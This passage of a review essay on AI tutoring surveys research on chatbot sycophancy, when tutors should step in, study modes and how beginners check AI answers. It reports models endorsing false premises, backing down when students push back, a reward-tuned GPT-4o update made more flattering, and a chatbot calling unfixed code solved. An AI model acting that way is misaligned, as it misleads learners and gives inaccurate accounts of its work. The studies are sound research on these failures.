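Each of these questions contained a false assumption, so a chatbot that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. But objecting too readily is a problem, since *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking assumptions poorly makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

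Newer models that reason step by step before answering do somewhat better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested about 13,000 claims, with wording that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. With reasoning switched on, models from 2025 failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the wording was strongest. Some of these failures have causes other than sycophancy. A model may answer a neutral question wrongly because it lacks the fact, and a model that writes a one-sided article is partly doing what the user asked. But models agreed with false claims more often as the wording got stronger, which suggests that a beginner who states a misconception firmly is less likely to be corrected.

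A learner's guess can also make the model more accurate when the guess is right. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggested answer. In the smallest model, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by about as much. Students who already had the right idea therefore got better answers than those who needed correcting. The larger models were less affected, and all five are now old.

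### Why models agree

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some scores reflect whether people liked the reply. A learner who mistakenly believes x + 2y = 500 may well prefer a reply that agrees, and can't mark it down for an error they haven't noticed. Training on many such ratings would reward agreement.

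In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and said it would add one.

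User approval may not be the only cause. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, then ranked them again. People with worse first rankings got worse advice, and the more of their mistakes the advice repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a user's ideas simply because words already in the conversation become more probable in the reply. Training people to ask for criticism made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the user had, but didn't significantly reduce how many of the user's wrong items the advice contained.

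### Debugging with a sycophantic chatbot

Bo and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects novices. They recruited 24 undergraduates at one university, most of whom had taken or were taking an introductory machine-learning course. Each student tried to fix two machine-learning programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four faults in each program. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the order varied between students.

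Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another model with access to the solutions inferred the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. Only the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the student's beliefs, so it often validated ideas that the other model had identified as wrong.

The researchers measured improvement on a scale where 0% was the faulty program's performance and 100% was its performance with every planted fault fixed. Students averaged 4.8% with the sycophantic chatbot and 49.3% with the other. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked it a question based on a misconception, got irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent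 several more messages trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from -100 to 100 where positive numbers mean a correct belief. The average rating is called confidence-weighted accuracy. Sycophancy lowered this average by an estimated 21.6 points but didn't significantly change the number of correct beliefs.

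These results are compatible because the average rises when a student starts to doubt a false belief, even if they don't give it up. The less sycophantic chatbot seems mainly to have made students less sure of their mistaken beliefs, without reliably correcting them. With the sycophantic chatbot, students' confidence in initially wrong beliefs didn't change significantly. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their data are better evidence that it leaves them in place.

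The 21.6-point loss seems to apply to students who used chatbots less in everyday life. For heavier users, the same statistical model implies a loss of only about 4 points. Perhaps they had learned to discount a chatbot's agreement, but a comparison within a group of 24 can't establish that.

Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another 21% noticed a difference unrelated to agreement, such as formatting or tone. The paper's summary combines these groups and reports that 71% noticed no difference. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some who noticed different replies thought their own questions had caused the difference.

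Sycophancy probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use than it did in this study. The researchers built the chatbots to differ, and the less sycophantic one was probably better at correcting mistakes than an ordinary chatbot because they gave it a list of those mistakes. They also encouraged students to start from their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with. They did not test the students again later, so the effect on lasting beliefs is unknown.

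### Giving in under pressure

A model may correct a mistake and then back down when the learner objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested this with 360 misconceptions from six school and university subjects. A simulated student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student pushed back in one of three ways. The table shows how often each model then endorsed or substantially blurred the misconception, with examples adapted to the fence problem.

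| Kind of pressure | Fence example | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea from another context | "With a river you only fence three sides" | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | "My notes say the gated side drops out" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again" | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models gave in about 14% of the time overall, which may be an underestimate. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models to judge the replies and settled disagreements themselves. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. When the other model flagged one, the researchers nearly always agreed that it was sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and judged 10 of them sycophantic. If that proportion held for all the replies that passed, the overall rate would be about 23%.

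Some of the strongest models of autumn 2026 do well on a related test. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student submits a correct solution to a problem about the forces in a truss (a framework of bars, as in a bridge) but insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. Being able to solve the problems didn't guarantee a good result, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of them itself but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions.

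High scores on this test don't show that a model would correct a mistake, because a model that approved every solution would get 100%. A tutor should also be able to accept a correction from a student who has found a real error, so never changing an answer isn't the right goal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts replies that go from right to wrong under pressure separately from those that go from wrong to right.

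### Deciding whether a misconception has gone

Refusing to agree with a mistake doesn't help much if the learner still believes the false rule afterwards. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure whether AI tutors could remove misconceptions in mathematics. Five fairly small open models tutored students simulated by GPT-5-mini in 2,250 conversations. After five rounds of tutoring, each student tried a new problem that tested the same misconception.

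The researchers scored the same conversations in three ways. The tutors succeeded 42.1% of the time if the student's answer had to match the expected text exactly, and 45.8% if any form of the right number counted. When a language model judged whether the student had understood, the success rate was 81.3%.

Suppose a student solving a problem about a fence with two gates explains that only the width of the gates comes off the total, but then makes an arithmetic slip. Exact matching would count this as a failure, while a judge might reasonably decide that the misconception had gone. The judge passed 949 conversations that exact matching failed. Of these, 222 contained the right number in another form. In the other 727, the judge gave credit for the reasoning or for an answer that the number check couldn't match.

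The judge's standard was much closer to that of human raters than exact matching was. In a sample of 100 clear conversations, the raters passed 88%, the judge 89% and exact matching 52%. The judge is probably the better measure of whether a misconception has gone, though a correct answer to another new problem would be stronger evidence.

The bigger doubt is about the simulated students. Lee and colleagues told some tutors which misconception the student had and told others the wrong one. The success rate was 76.6% with the correct diagnosis and 80.8% with the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Either the tutors made little use of the diagnosis, or the students recovered whatever the tutor told them.

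*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) supports the second explanation. It tested seven models in the role of students with misconceptions, and they gave up their wrong answers at similarly high rates whatever feedback they got. The simulated students in MisconceptDialogue solved only 6.6% of the problems without tutoring, so they did need some help, but they may still have been far too easy to persuade. Real students can be more stubborn. One student in the debugging experiment dismissed the less sycophantic chatbot's correct warning about a fault, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of that warning.

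### Kindness and correction

Blunt correction may discourage beginners, and a beginner who closes the chat gets no further help. Kasneci and Kasneci take this objection seriously and cite earlier research showing that feedback can harm performance. They accept that a tutor may soften its tone or follow a teacher's conventions, such as a particular notation. They object only when the softening leaves the misconception uncorrected.

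In the fence problem, the assistant could say "You're right that the gate saves some fence, but it saves only 10 feet" or "That's a reasonable way to set it up." Both replies are equally friendly, but only the first corrects the mistake in the learner's equation.

The debugging experiment gives some evidence that learners accept friendly correction. Students enjoyed the two chatbots about equally and felt more engaged with the one that corrected them, although 24 people may be too few to reveal a modest loss of enjoyment. Students disagreed about tone: two said a friendly chatbot encouraged them to ask questions, while another found agreeableness so suspicious that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

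Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training language models to be warmer and more empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood by its correction in about 91% of the conversations where a student pleaded not to be told they were wrong, so a model can often be warm and still correct a student. To find out whether warmth helps beginners, researchers would need to give them the same correction in a warm or a blunt tone, then check who kept working and who still held the false belief a week later.

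## When an assistant should help and when it should wait

Developers of AI tutors have to decide when to correct a learner as well as how. Explaining the gate can help someone who has just written the wrong equation, but it spoils the problem for someone who hasn't started. If the tutor waits for a question, a learner who doesn't notice the mistake may never get help. Tutors follow several rules for when to help, shown here with the fence problem.

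| Rule | What happens with the fence problem |
|---|---|
| Help on request | The learner can ask for anything at any time, even before writing an equation |
| Help after an attempt | The tutor comments only once the learner has written an equation |
| Help after a mistake | The tutor steps in, unasked, if the equation is wrong |
| Hints that grow | The tutor asks for the full perimeter, then asks how much of the side the gate takes up, and finally gives the equation |
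| Help that fades | The learner sees a full solution for one yard, part of a solution for the next, and none after that |

A tutor can combine these rules, for instance by stepping in after a mistake with hints that grow.

### Help that pupils had to ask for

Khanmigo is the AI tutor on Khan Academy, a website with maths videos and exercises. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports a trial of Khanmigo over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes on most days. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software but no AI tutor.

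Khanmigo asked questions and gave hints, and it was configured not to give answers. Pupils could open it with one click from any exercise.

Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per school year than the others. The estimate rose from 0.02 SD in the first year to 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, but chance could explain the difference.

The trial introduced the website and the tutor together, so it can't show directly how much Khanmigo contributed. But Eames and colleagues (2026) had already estimated what pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. They put it at 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year, rising to 0.0086 SD in classes that turned their practice into new skills most efficiently. Pupils in the Tennessee trial averaged 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone should have produced a gain between

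$$10.8 \times 0.0047 \approx 0.05\ \text{SD} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10.8 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.09\ \text{SD}$$

The gain of 0.08 SD falls in that range, so practice could explain all of it. Khanmigo may still have helped a little, because all these figures are uncertain and the comparison grades were practising maths too.

The tutor may have made so little difference because pupils seldom asked it for help. In the second year, 96% of the 563 pupils with usable records wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 14% of exercises. The median was only slightly higher, at 17%, for exercises in which pupils made a mistake.

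Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and the rest had nothing to do with the exercise. The short answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, since a Socratic tutor asks for them. But one pupil wanted the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

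Angel Chung, who led the Python trial in Taipei, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know". Even after the software marks an equation wrong, a learner has to put their confusion into words, and going on to the next exercise is easier.

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after an exercise loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo takes a more active part throughout practice, but the new version came too late for the trial.

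### Help that arrived after a mistake

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a more active tutor in the same school district. They built a practice website called NUMI, which more than 6,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 used for one maths lesson in March 2026. All pupils got a short video and practice questions. A randomly chosen half saw a worked solution after each mistake. The other half had an AI tutor that guided them through the solution step by step after their first mistake, then alternated between worked solutions and guided help.

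Pupils with the AI could also click a button for help before answering, but they got only a two-option question about the first step. One option was based on a plausible misconception. The button then disappeared until they had attempted two more questions.

The researchers also randomly chose half of the pupils to follow a mastery rule, which required three right answers in a row before they could move on. The rule was meant to make help worth using, because a pupil who didn't understand one solution would still have to solve the next question. The table compares pupils who followed this rule with and without AI.

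| Outcome | With AI help, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Next question right after a mistake | 8.5 percentage points more often |
| Attempts needed to get another right answer | About one fewer |
| Time needed to get another right answer | 2.9 minutes longer |
| Practised topic, one week later | 40.2% right instead of 37.0% |
| Topic they hadn't practised, one week later | Almost no difference |

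The results after mistakes are less reliable than they look. AI help prevented some mistakes, so the pupils who still made them may have differed between the groups. The delayed test avoids that problem, but the advantage of about 3 points there comes from a single question and could be chance (p = 0.065). If the difference is real, it isn't trivial, because among pupils with neither AI nor the mastery rule, the matching question was only 4.3 points easier for those who had practised its topic. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that the study offers "at least some hints" that AI has value compared with no AI.

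Without AI, the mastery rule led pupils to do 4.6 more questions on the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three right in a row, but it did not improve their scores a week later. Luck may be part of the reason. A pupil with an even chance on every question has a 51% chance of getting three right in a row within ten questions, and so of appearing to have mastered the topic (520 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers contain such a run).

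AI without the rule didn't produce a detectable gain either. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that AI and the rule work better together. That is plausible, but the difference is too uncertain to establish it.

Pupils used NUMI's help much more than other pupils had used Khanmigo's. Those with AI and the mastery rule went through an average of 2.3 guided solutions in one lesson, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about the maths. Novelty may explain some of the difference, since they used NUMI only once, while the Khanmigo pupils had months to lose interest. The help also took time, so pupils reached fewer of the later questions before the lesson ended.

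### Questions instead of explanations

The fence problem comes from an experiment that tested what a tutor should say after a mistake. Asher and colleagues recruited 400 adults online who had just failed to write an equation for a yard along a river. The adults practised three other problems: a yard with a gate, one with dividing fences and one built from materials at different prices. For each, they had to sketch the yard and write an equation before getting any feedback.

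One group then saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a diagram and a general explanation, the same for everyone. A third group got all of that and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about what they had done wrong. The fourth group chatted with the same model, set up as a Socratic tutor that asked questions. If a participant hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor gave it and explained it.

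The hints in these chats grew more specific. The participant who thought the gate removed a whole side left that side out a second time. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it. That question nearly gave the answer away, and the participant then wrote the right equation. Throughout the chat, the tutor praised what was right and never said outright that x + 2y = 500 was wrong.

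Everyone took a test straight afterwards. It had harder versions of the three practised problems, a new problem with a missing side, and a challenge problem that combined several features. The scores are percentages of the available points.

| Feedback | Practised types | Missing side | Challenge | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 minutes |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
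| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 minutes |

The tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. On the types of problem they had practised, the tutor group scored 0.24 SD higher than the average of the two explanation groups (p = 0.048). Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted no benefit before they collected the data, so they had little reason to look for this result. But a p-value so close to 0.05 is weak evidence, and the personalised group's low scores account for part of the gap. The tutor group's advantage over the general explanation group alone was only about 6 percentage points.

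Socratic tutoring gave no advantage in finding the missing side or solving the challenge problem. All four groups did much better at finding the missing side than on the initial river problem, where they averaged 15%. Practice presumably helped, but scores would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had selected people who had just got such a problem wrong.

The personalised explanations identified the participant's own mistake but were no better than the general explanation. They may have given people more to read without telling them much they couldn't see by comparing their equation with the correct one. Participants rated them as more helpful than the correct equation alone (4.8 against 4.2 out of 6), even though the two groups scored almost the same on the practised problems.

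The Socratic group felt better prepared than the explanation groups, by 0.52 SD. Their confidence was partly justified, because they did better on problems like the ones they had practised. But the same confidence could mislead someone who next meets a different kind of problem.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that the groups did not practise for the same length of time. The explanation groups took about seven minutes for all three problems, and the Socratic group took about six minutes longer. With those extra six minutes, the explanation groups could have done nearly three more problems and might have caught up with or overtaken the Socratic group, but nobody has tested this.

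### Making students try first

Everyone in Asher and colleagues' experiment attempted the problem before getting help, so the experiment can't show whether waiting for an attempt matters. Singh, Brooks and colleagues tested this in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), using an online data science course at the University of Michigan. They showed 97 graduate students a faulty program beside a correct one and asked them to write a hint for the person who made the mistakes. To do this, the students had to find the faults and explain them without giving away the solution.

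Some students worked alone. Others could click to see a hint written by GPT-4 at any time. A third group had to write their own hint before seeing the AI's, then revise their own. The researchers deliberately included AI hints of varying quality and warned students that the hints might be wrong.

Students who tried the task before getting AI help wrote the best hints, about one point better on a seven-point scale than those of students who worked alone. Of their hints, 12.5% failed to identify any of the mistakes, compared with 25% when AI help was available throughout and 45% without AI. But the difference between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant, and their results measure what students produced while they had AI help.

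A test at the end of the course gives better evidence about learning. Students who had worked alone and those who had tried first both averaged 5.7 out of 10, while those who could get help at any time averaged 4.8. This favours waiting, but the difference could easily be chance, because the comparison included only 55 students and many others had skipped the test.

Trying first also didn't protect students from the AI's omissions. In both AI groups, most students missed the mistakes that the AI's hint left out, even an obvious one about rounding. One student removed a correct fix from their original hint after reading the AI's version. An attempt gives a learner something to compare with the AI's reply, but a beginner may assume every difference is their own error.

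### The study modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Students outside these experiments are more likely to encounter guided help as a setting in a general assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) promised that one such setting, in ChatGPT, would give step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. At launch, study mode ran on extra instructions to the ordinary model, which OpenAI warned would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

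OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, describes a mode that works on every plan and with every model. The mode can ask what the learner already knows, break a problem into steps, set quizzes and comment on the answers. It may sometimes give a direct answer. Parents can schedule "study hours" in which a teenager's new chats start in study mode, and some universities can require it for ordinary chats.

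Claude's learning mode asks questions to help students find answers themselves, according to Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together*. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported that Anthropic first offered the mode to universities in 2025 and later opened it to everyone as a style called "Learning".

Gemini's version is called Guided Learning. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* says better prompts weren't enough to make a useful learning tool, so the company built the mode on LearnLM, which pupils also used in the Eedi trial. Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, updated in July 2026, says the mode is free and among the best AI tutors its reviewer had tried.

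The largest trial of any of these modes took place in Sierra Leone, where teachers were asked to use Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in all. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports that it raised maths scores by 0.26 SD among 1,763 pupils. That is a large effect for ordinary schools, but because teachers led the sessions, the trial doesn't show what pupils would gain if they had to choose the mode themselves. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from guidance rather than from the other changes to their lessons.

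OpenAI ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. According to TechDefused, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than students using ordinary online resources. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that only the microeconomics students gained. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so that gain isn't evidence that study mode works better than the standard version.

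Google and OpenAI both tested their own products. Independent researchers don't seem to have published a randomised trial of any of the three modes yet.

### Objections to withholding the answer

Learners can easily get round a tutor that withholds answers. *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (Axios, 2025) reports that users can switch study mode off mid-conversation. A school or parent can make this harder, but a pupil can still open another chatbot. Many people will want to, judging by Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, in which many participants mainly wanted answers. Pupils may therefore get much better results from a tutor in supervised lessons than from the same tutor at home.

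Guarded tutors can still help people who choose to use them. For everyone else, the remedy probably has to come from outside the chat. A pupil who expects a test without AI has more reason to learn the method, although that didn't stop the Turkish pupils from asking for answers.

Guidance can also be annoying. A reviewer for Android Authority liked Guided Learning's quizzes but found Gemini a "maddening teacher". Yet Asher and colleagues' participants found Socratic tutoring less frustrating than explanations, by 0.39 SD, even though it took nearly twice as long. They also found it less burdensome, especially those who had done worst on the river problem.

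These participants knew little about the topic, but they were paid adults, and the tutor gave them the answer if they stayed stuck. Those who corrected more of their mistakes were less frustrated. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that learners would like a tutor much less if it kept asking questions they couldn't answer. The Khanmigo pupils who typed "idk" may have been in that position.

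The objection that adults may just want the answer is easier to accept. The owner of the dog daycare may only need to know how much fence to buy, and has no reason to practise constraint equations first. In that case, an assistant should just give a correct answer.

A pupil with homework can send the same message as someone who just needs the result. The assistant could ask whether the person wants to work it out, though a pupil in a hurry will often choose the result. Separate study modes also leave that choice to the user. For younger pupils, it makes more sense for a school or parent to choose.

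### A step-by-step policy for giving help

For someone who does want to learn, the evidence supports roughly the following sequence. Nobody has tested all of it together.

1. Find out whether the learner can make a sensible attempt. Someone who can't write the perimeter of a plain rectangle should first study a worked example of that. The evidence for examples is strong in mathematics, but it comes mostly from research without AI.

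2. If the learner knows enough, ask for an attempt before explaining anything. Studies of productive failure support this for understanding and transfer, and the losses among people who could get answers immediately are a further reason to wait. Singh and colleagues' direct comparison of early and late AI help was too small to settle the matter.

3. Respond to a mistake without waiting for a question, and say clearly what is wrong. The Khanmigo records are good evidence that pupils often won't ask. NUMI's guided solutions helped pupils recover, but the evidence that this lasted a week is weak. The case for saying outright that the equation is wrong comes from research on correcting misconceptions, since these trials didn't test it.

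4. Start with a question that leaves most of the work to the learner, and make the next one more specific if they are still stuck. Asher and colleagues found a modest benefit from this on similar problems, but only on an immediate test and with extra practice time.

5. After a few failed tries, give the answer and explain it. Feedback matters most after a mistake, and endless questions would leave some learners without any. Six replies worked tolerably well for the fence problems, but no experiment has compared different limits.

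6. Give less help on the next problem, then set one with a different structure and no help. Earlier research supports fading, though the trials of Khanmigo, NUMI and the Socratic tutor didn't test it. The different structure matters because the Socratic group's advantage didn't extend beyond the types of problem they had practised.

7. Test the learner again several days later, without AI. Three right answers in a row during practice didn't predict lasting gains in the NUMI experiment, and recalling something after a delay is also good practice. A learner who leaves out a whole side again should go back to step 3.

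## Helping beginners check what an assistant says

Learners usually can't judge an assistant's answer without the knowledge they were asking for. Someone who understands gates can see that the equation x + 2y = 500 leaves out part of the fence, but they wouldn't have needed to ask.

Even people who use AI regularly find it hard to tell a wrong answer from a right one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. On average, participants rated the accuracy of right replies 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong replies didn't look wrong to most participants, though people might look harder at an answer they were going to use.

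In the physics problem, a force of 4 newtons pushes a 2-kilogram block over a frictionless surface. The acceleration is 4/2 = 2 metres per second squared, but the wrong reply gave 8, the product of the two numbers. Someone who has forgotten the formula could still catch this by imagining the same force on a heavier block. Under the wrong formula, a 20-kilogram block would speed up ten times as fast as the 2-kilogram one, but anyone who has pushed a shopping trolley knows that a full one is harder to speed up than an empty one.

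### Checks that need little knowledge

Some checks ask much less of a beginner than others.

| Check | On the fence problem | What the learner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Put in numbers | Choose a value for x, work out y and add up the fence on a sketch | How to add up the sides |
| Compare units | See whether every term is in feet | That you can't subtract feet from square feet |
| Use another method | Start with all four sides and take off the gate | A second way to solve the problem |
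| Look in a trusted source | Find a textbook example with a gate | Which examples are really similar |
| Ask for the opposing case | Ask why the equation might be wrong | Enough to judge between two arguments |

Other checks need real expertise, such as deciding whether a method suits the problem or noticing that an explanation has left something out.

Suppose a chatbot gives the equation x + 2y = 500. The learner chooses x = 100 and gets y = 200. They sketch a yard of that size, mark the 10-foot gate and add up the fence, which comes to 200 + 200 + 100 + 90 = 590 feet. The daycare has only 500 feet of fencing, so the equation is wrong. The learner needs the sketch because putting 100 and 200 back into the equation only checks the arithmetic.

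This check can miss the error if the learner picks an unlucky number. With x = 10, the equation gives y = 245, and the fence on the sketch comes to 245 + 245 + 10 + 0 = 500 feet. The wrong equation passes because a 10-foot gate takes up all of a 10-foot side. A learner could easily choose 10, since it appears in the problem, so a second number is worth trying.

A learner who already believes that a gate removes a side will leave that side off the sketch too, count 200 + 200 + 100 = 500, and conclude that the equation is right. Putting in numbers can show that the equation conflicts with the learner's picture of the yard, but it can't correct a mistake in the picture.

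Comparing units also misses this error, because every term in x + 2y = 500 is in feet. It would catch xy - 10 = 500, which subtracts feet from square feet. It would also catch the wrong physics reply if the learner knows that a newton is a kilogram-metre per second squared. Multiplying newtons by kilograms leaves kilograms squared in the answer, and the units of acceleration don't include kilograms. The reply dropped the units halfway through and put the correct ones back in the last sentence, so the final answer looked fine.

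A check can also reveal an error without helping the learner fix it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* describes a student who asked a chatbot to fix an error in their code. The chatbot corrected the code, but the student copied only part of the correction, so the same error message appeared again. The student couldn't understand the message, and the chatbot's replies still described the problem as solved.

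Asking for the opposing case is risky because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a student objects. It is safer to ask a neutral question in a new chat, such as "Does a 10-foot gate in a 100-foot side remove the need for the whole side?" The tests with myths about the brain showed that models recognise misconceptions better when asked about them directly. But a learner will think to ask this question only if they already suspect a mistake about the gate.

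### Who looks things up

In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% of 1,000 AI users said they checked chatbot answers at least sometimes. Recorded behavior is less encouraging. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

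Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. People who trusted chatbots more searched less. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how much people searched. They also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis than when it was neutral.

Opening more web pages didn't predict more correct answers. But this is weak evidence about whether looking up perimeters in a textbook would help, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results.

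### Asking the same model again, or another one

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they spot a model's errors. Only 46% of the useful comments described any kind of verification. The others described noticing replies that seemed illogical, unexpected or too general, which a student can do only with some idea of what to expect.

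Thirty percent of the comments about verification involved going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. One student reasoned that if the answer keeps changing, the model is probably guessing. That is sensible, but a model can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.1 did in physics.

A different model gives a more independent opinion, but it often makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that this agreement is higher among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions,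 but a beginner would still have to work out which of the 15 answers to believe.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI source tended to do better when the first chatbot was right, but that the other source made no significant difference when the first was wrong. These are correlations, but they suggest that beginners should take agreement between two models as only mild reassurance. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong and the question needs another check.

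### Shorter replies and constant doubt

After finding that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's errors, Li and colleagues tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic, perhaps because a missing step is easier to see in three sentences than in three paragraphs, but learners didn't consult other resources any more than before. Brevity probably helps less when the error is a false statement, since a beginner has no more reason to doubt "the gate removes a side" in a short reply than in a long one.

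Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The setting was again quasi-experimental, so neither result is firm.

A warning that never varies can make people more careful in general, but it can't tell them which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If it expresses doubt about all 100, the chance that a doubtful answer is wrong is 10%, exactly what it was without the warning. Now suppose it expresses doubt about 8 of the 10 wrong answers and only 9 of the 90 right ones. Then

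$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{doubt}) = \frac{8}{8+9} \approx 47\%$$

and only 2 of the other 83 answers, or 2.4%, are wrong. A learner who checked the 17 doubtful answers could catch most of the errors.

Beginners who constantly doubt an assistant can also reject its correct answers. In the field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and then answered wrongly in 46 of 315 cases. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13. A chatbot that made these students more suspicious might have lowered their scores.

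A useful warning has to be well calibrated, and the chatbot's confidence also has to be lower when it is wrong than when it is right. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its warning doesn't help beginners tell which answers to doubt. Developers would need to check for this difference in confidence on questions that beginners actually ask, including ones based on a misconception. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (2026) notes that models often express confidence inconsistently or with poor calibration, and that research on this in education is particularly limited.

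Learners also have to know what a confidence percentage means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some thought the percentage was the chance that the reply was right, while others thought it was the share of the reply that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the reply.

In their experiment, people rated the accuracy of replies at 3.77 on average when they came with a high-confidence message and 3.62 when they came with a low-confidence one. That difference is about as large as the difference between their ratings of right and wrong replies. The researchers assigned the messages regardless of whether the reply was right, so a message that didn't match the reply's accuracy could cancel out the little that people noticed for themselves.

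### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An assistant can also make people commit to an answer before it shows them its own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this reduced over-reliance (acting on wrong or unhelpful AI advice) but didn't eliminate it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tests whether people who commit first also learn more.

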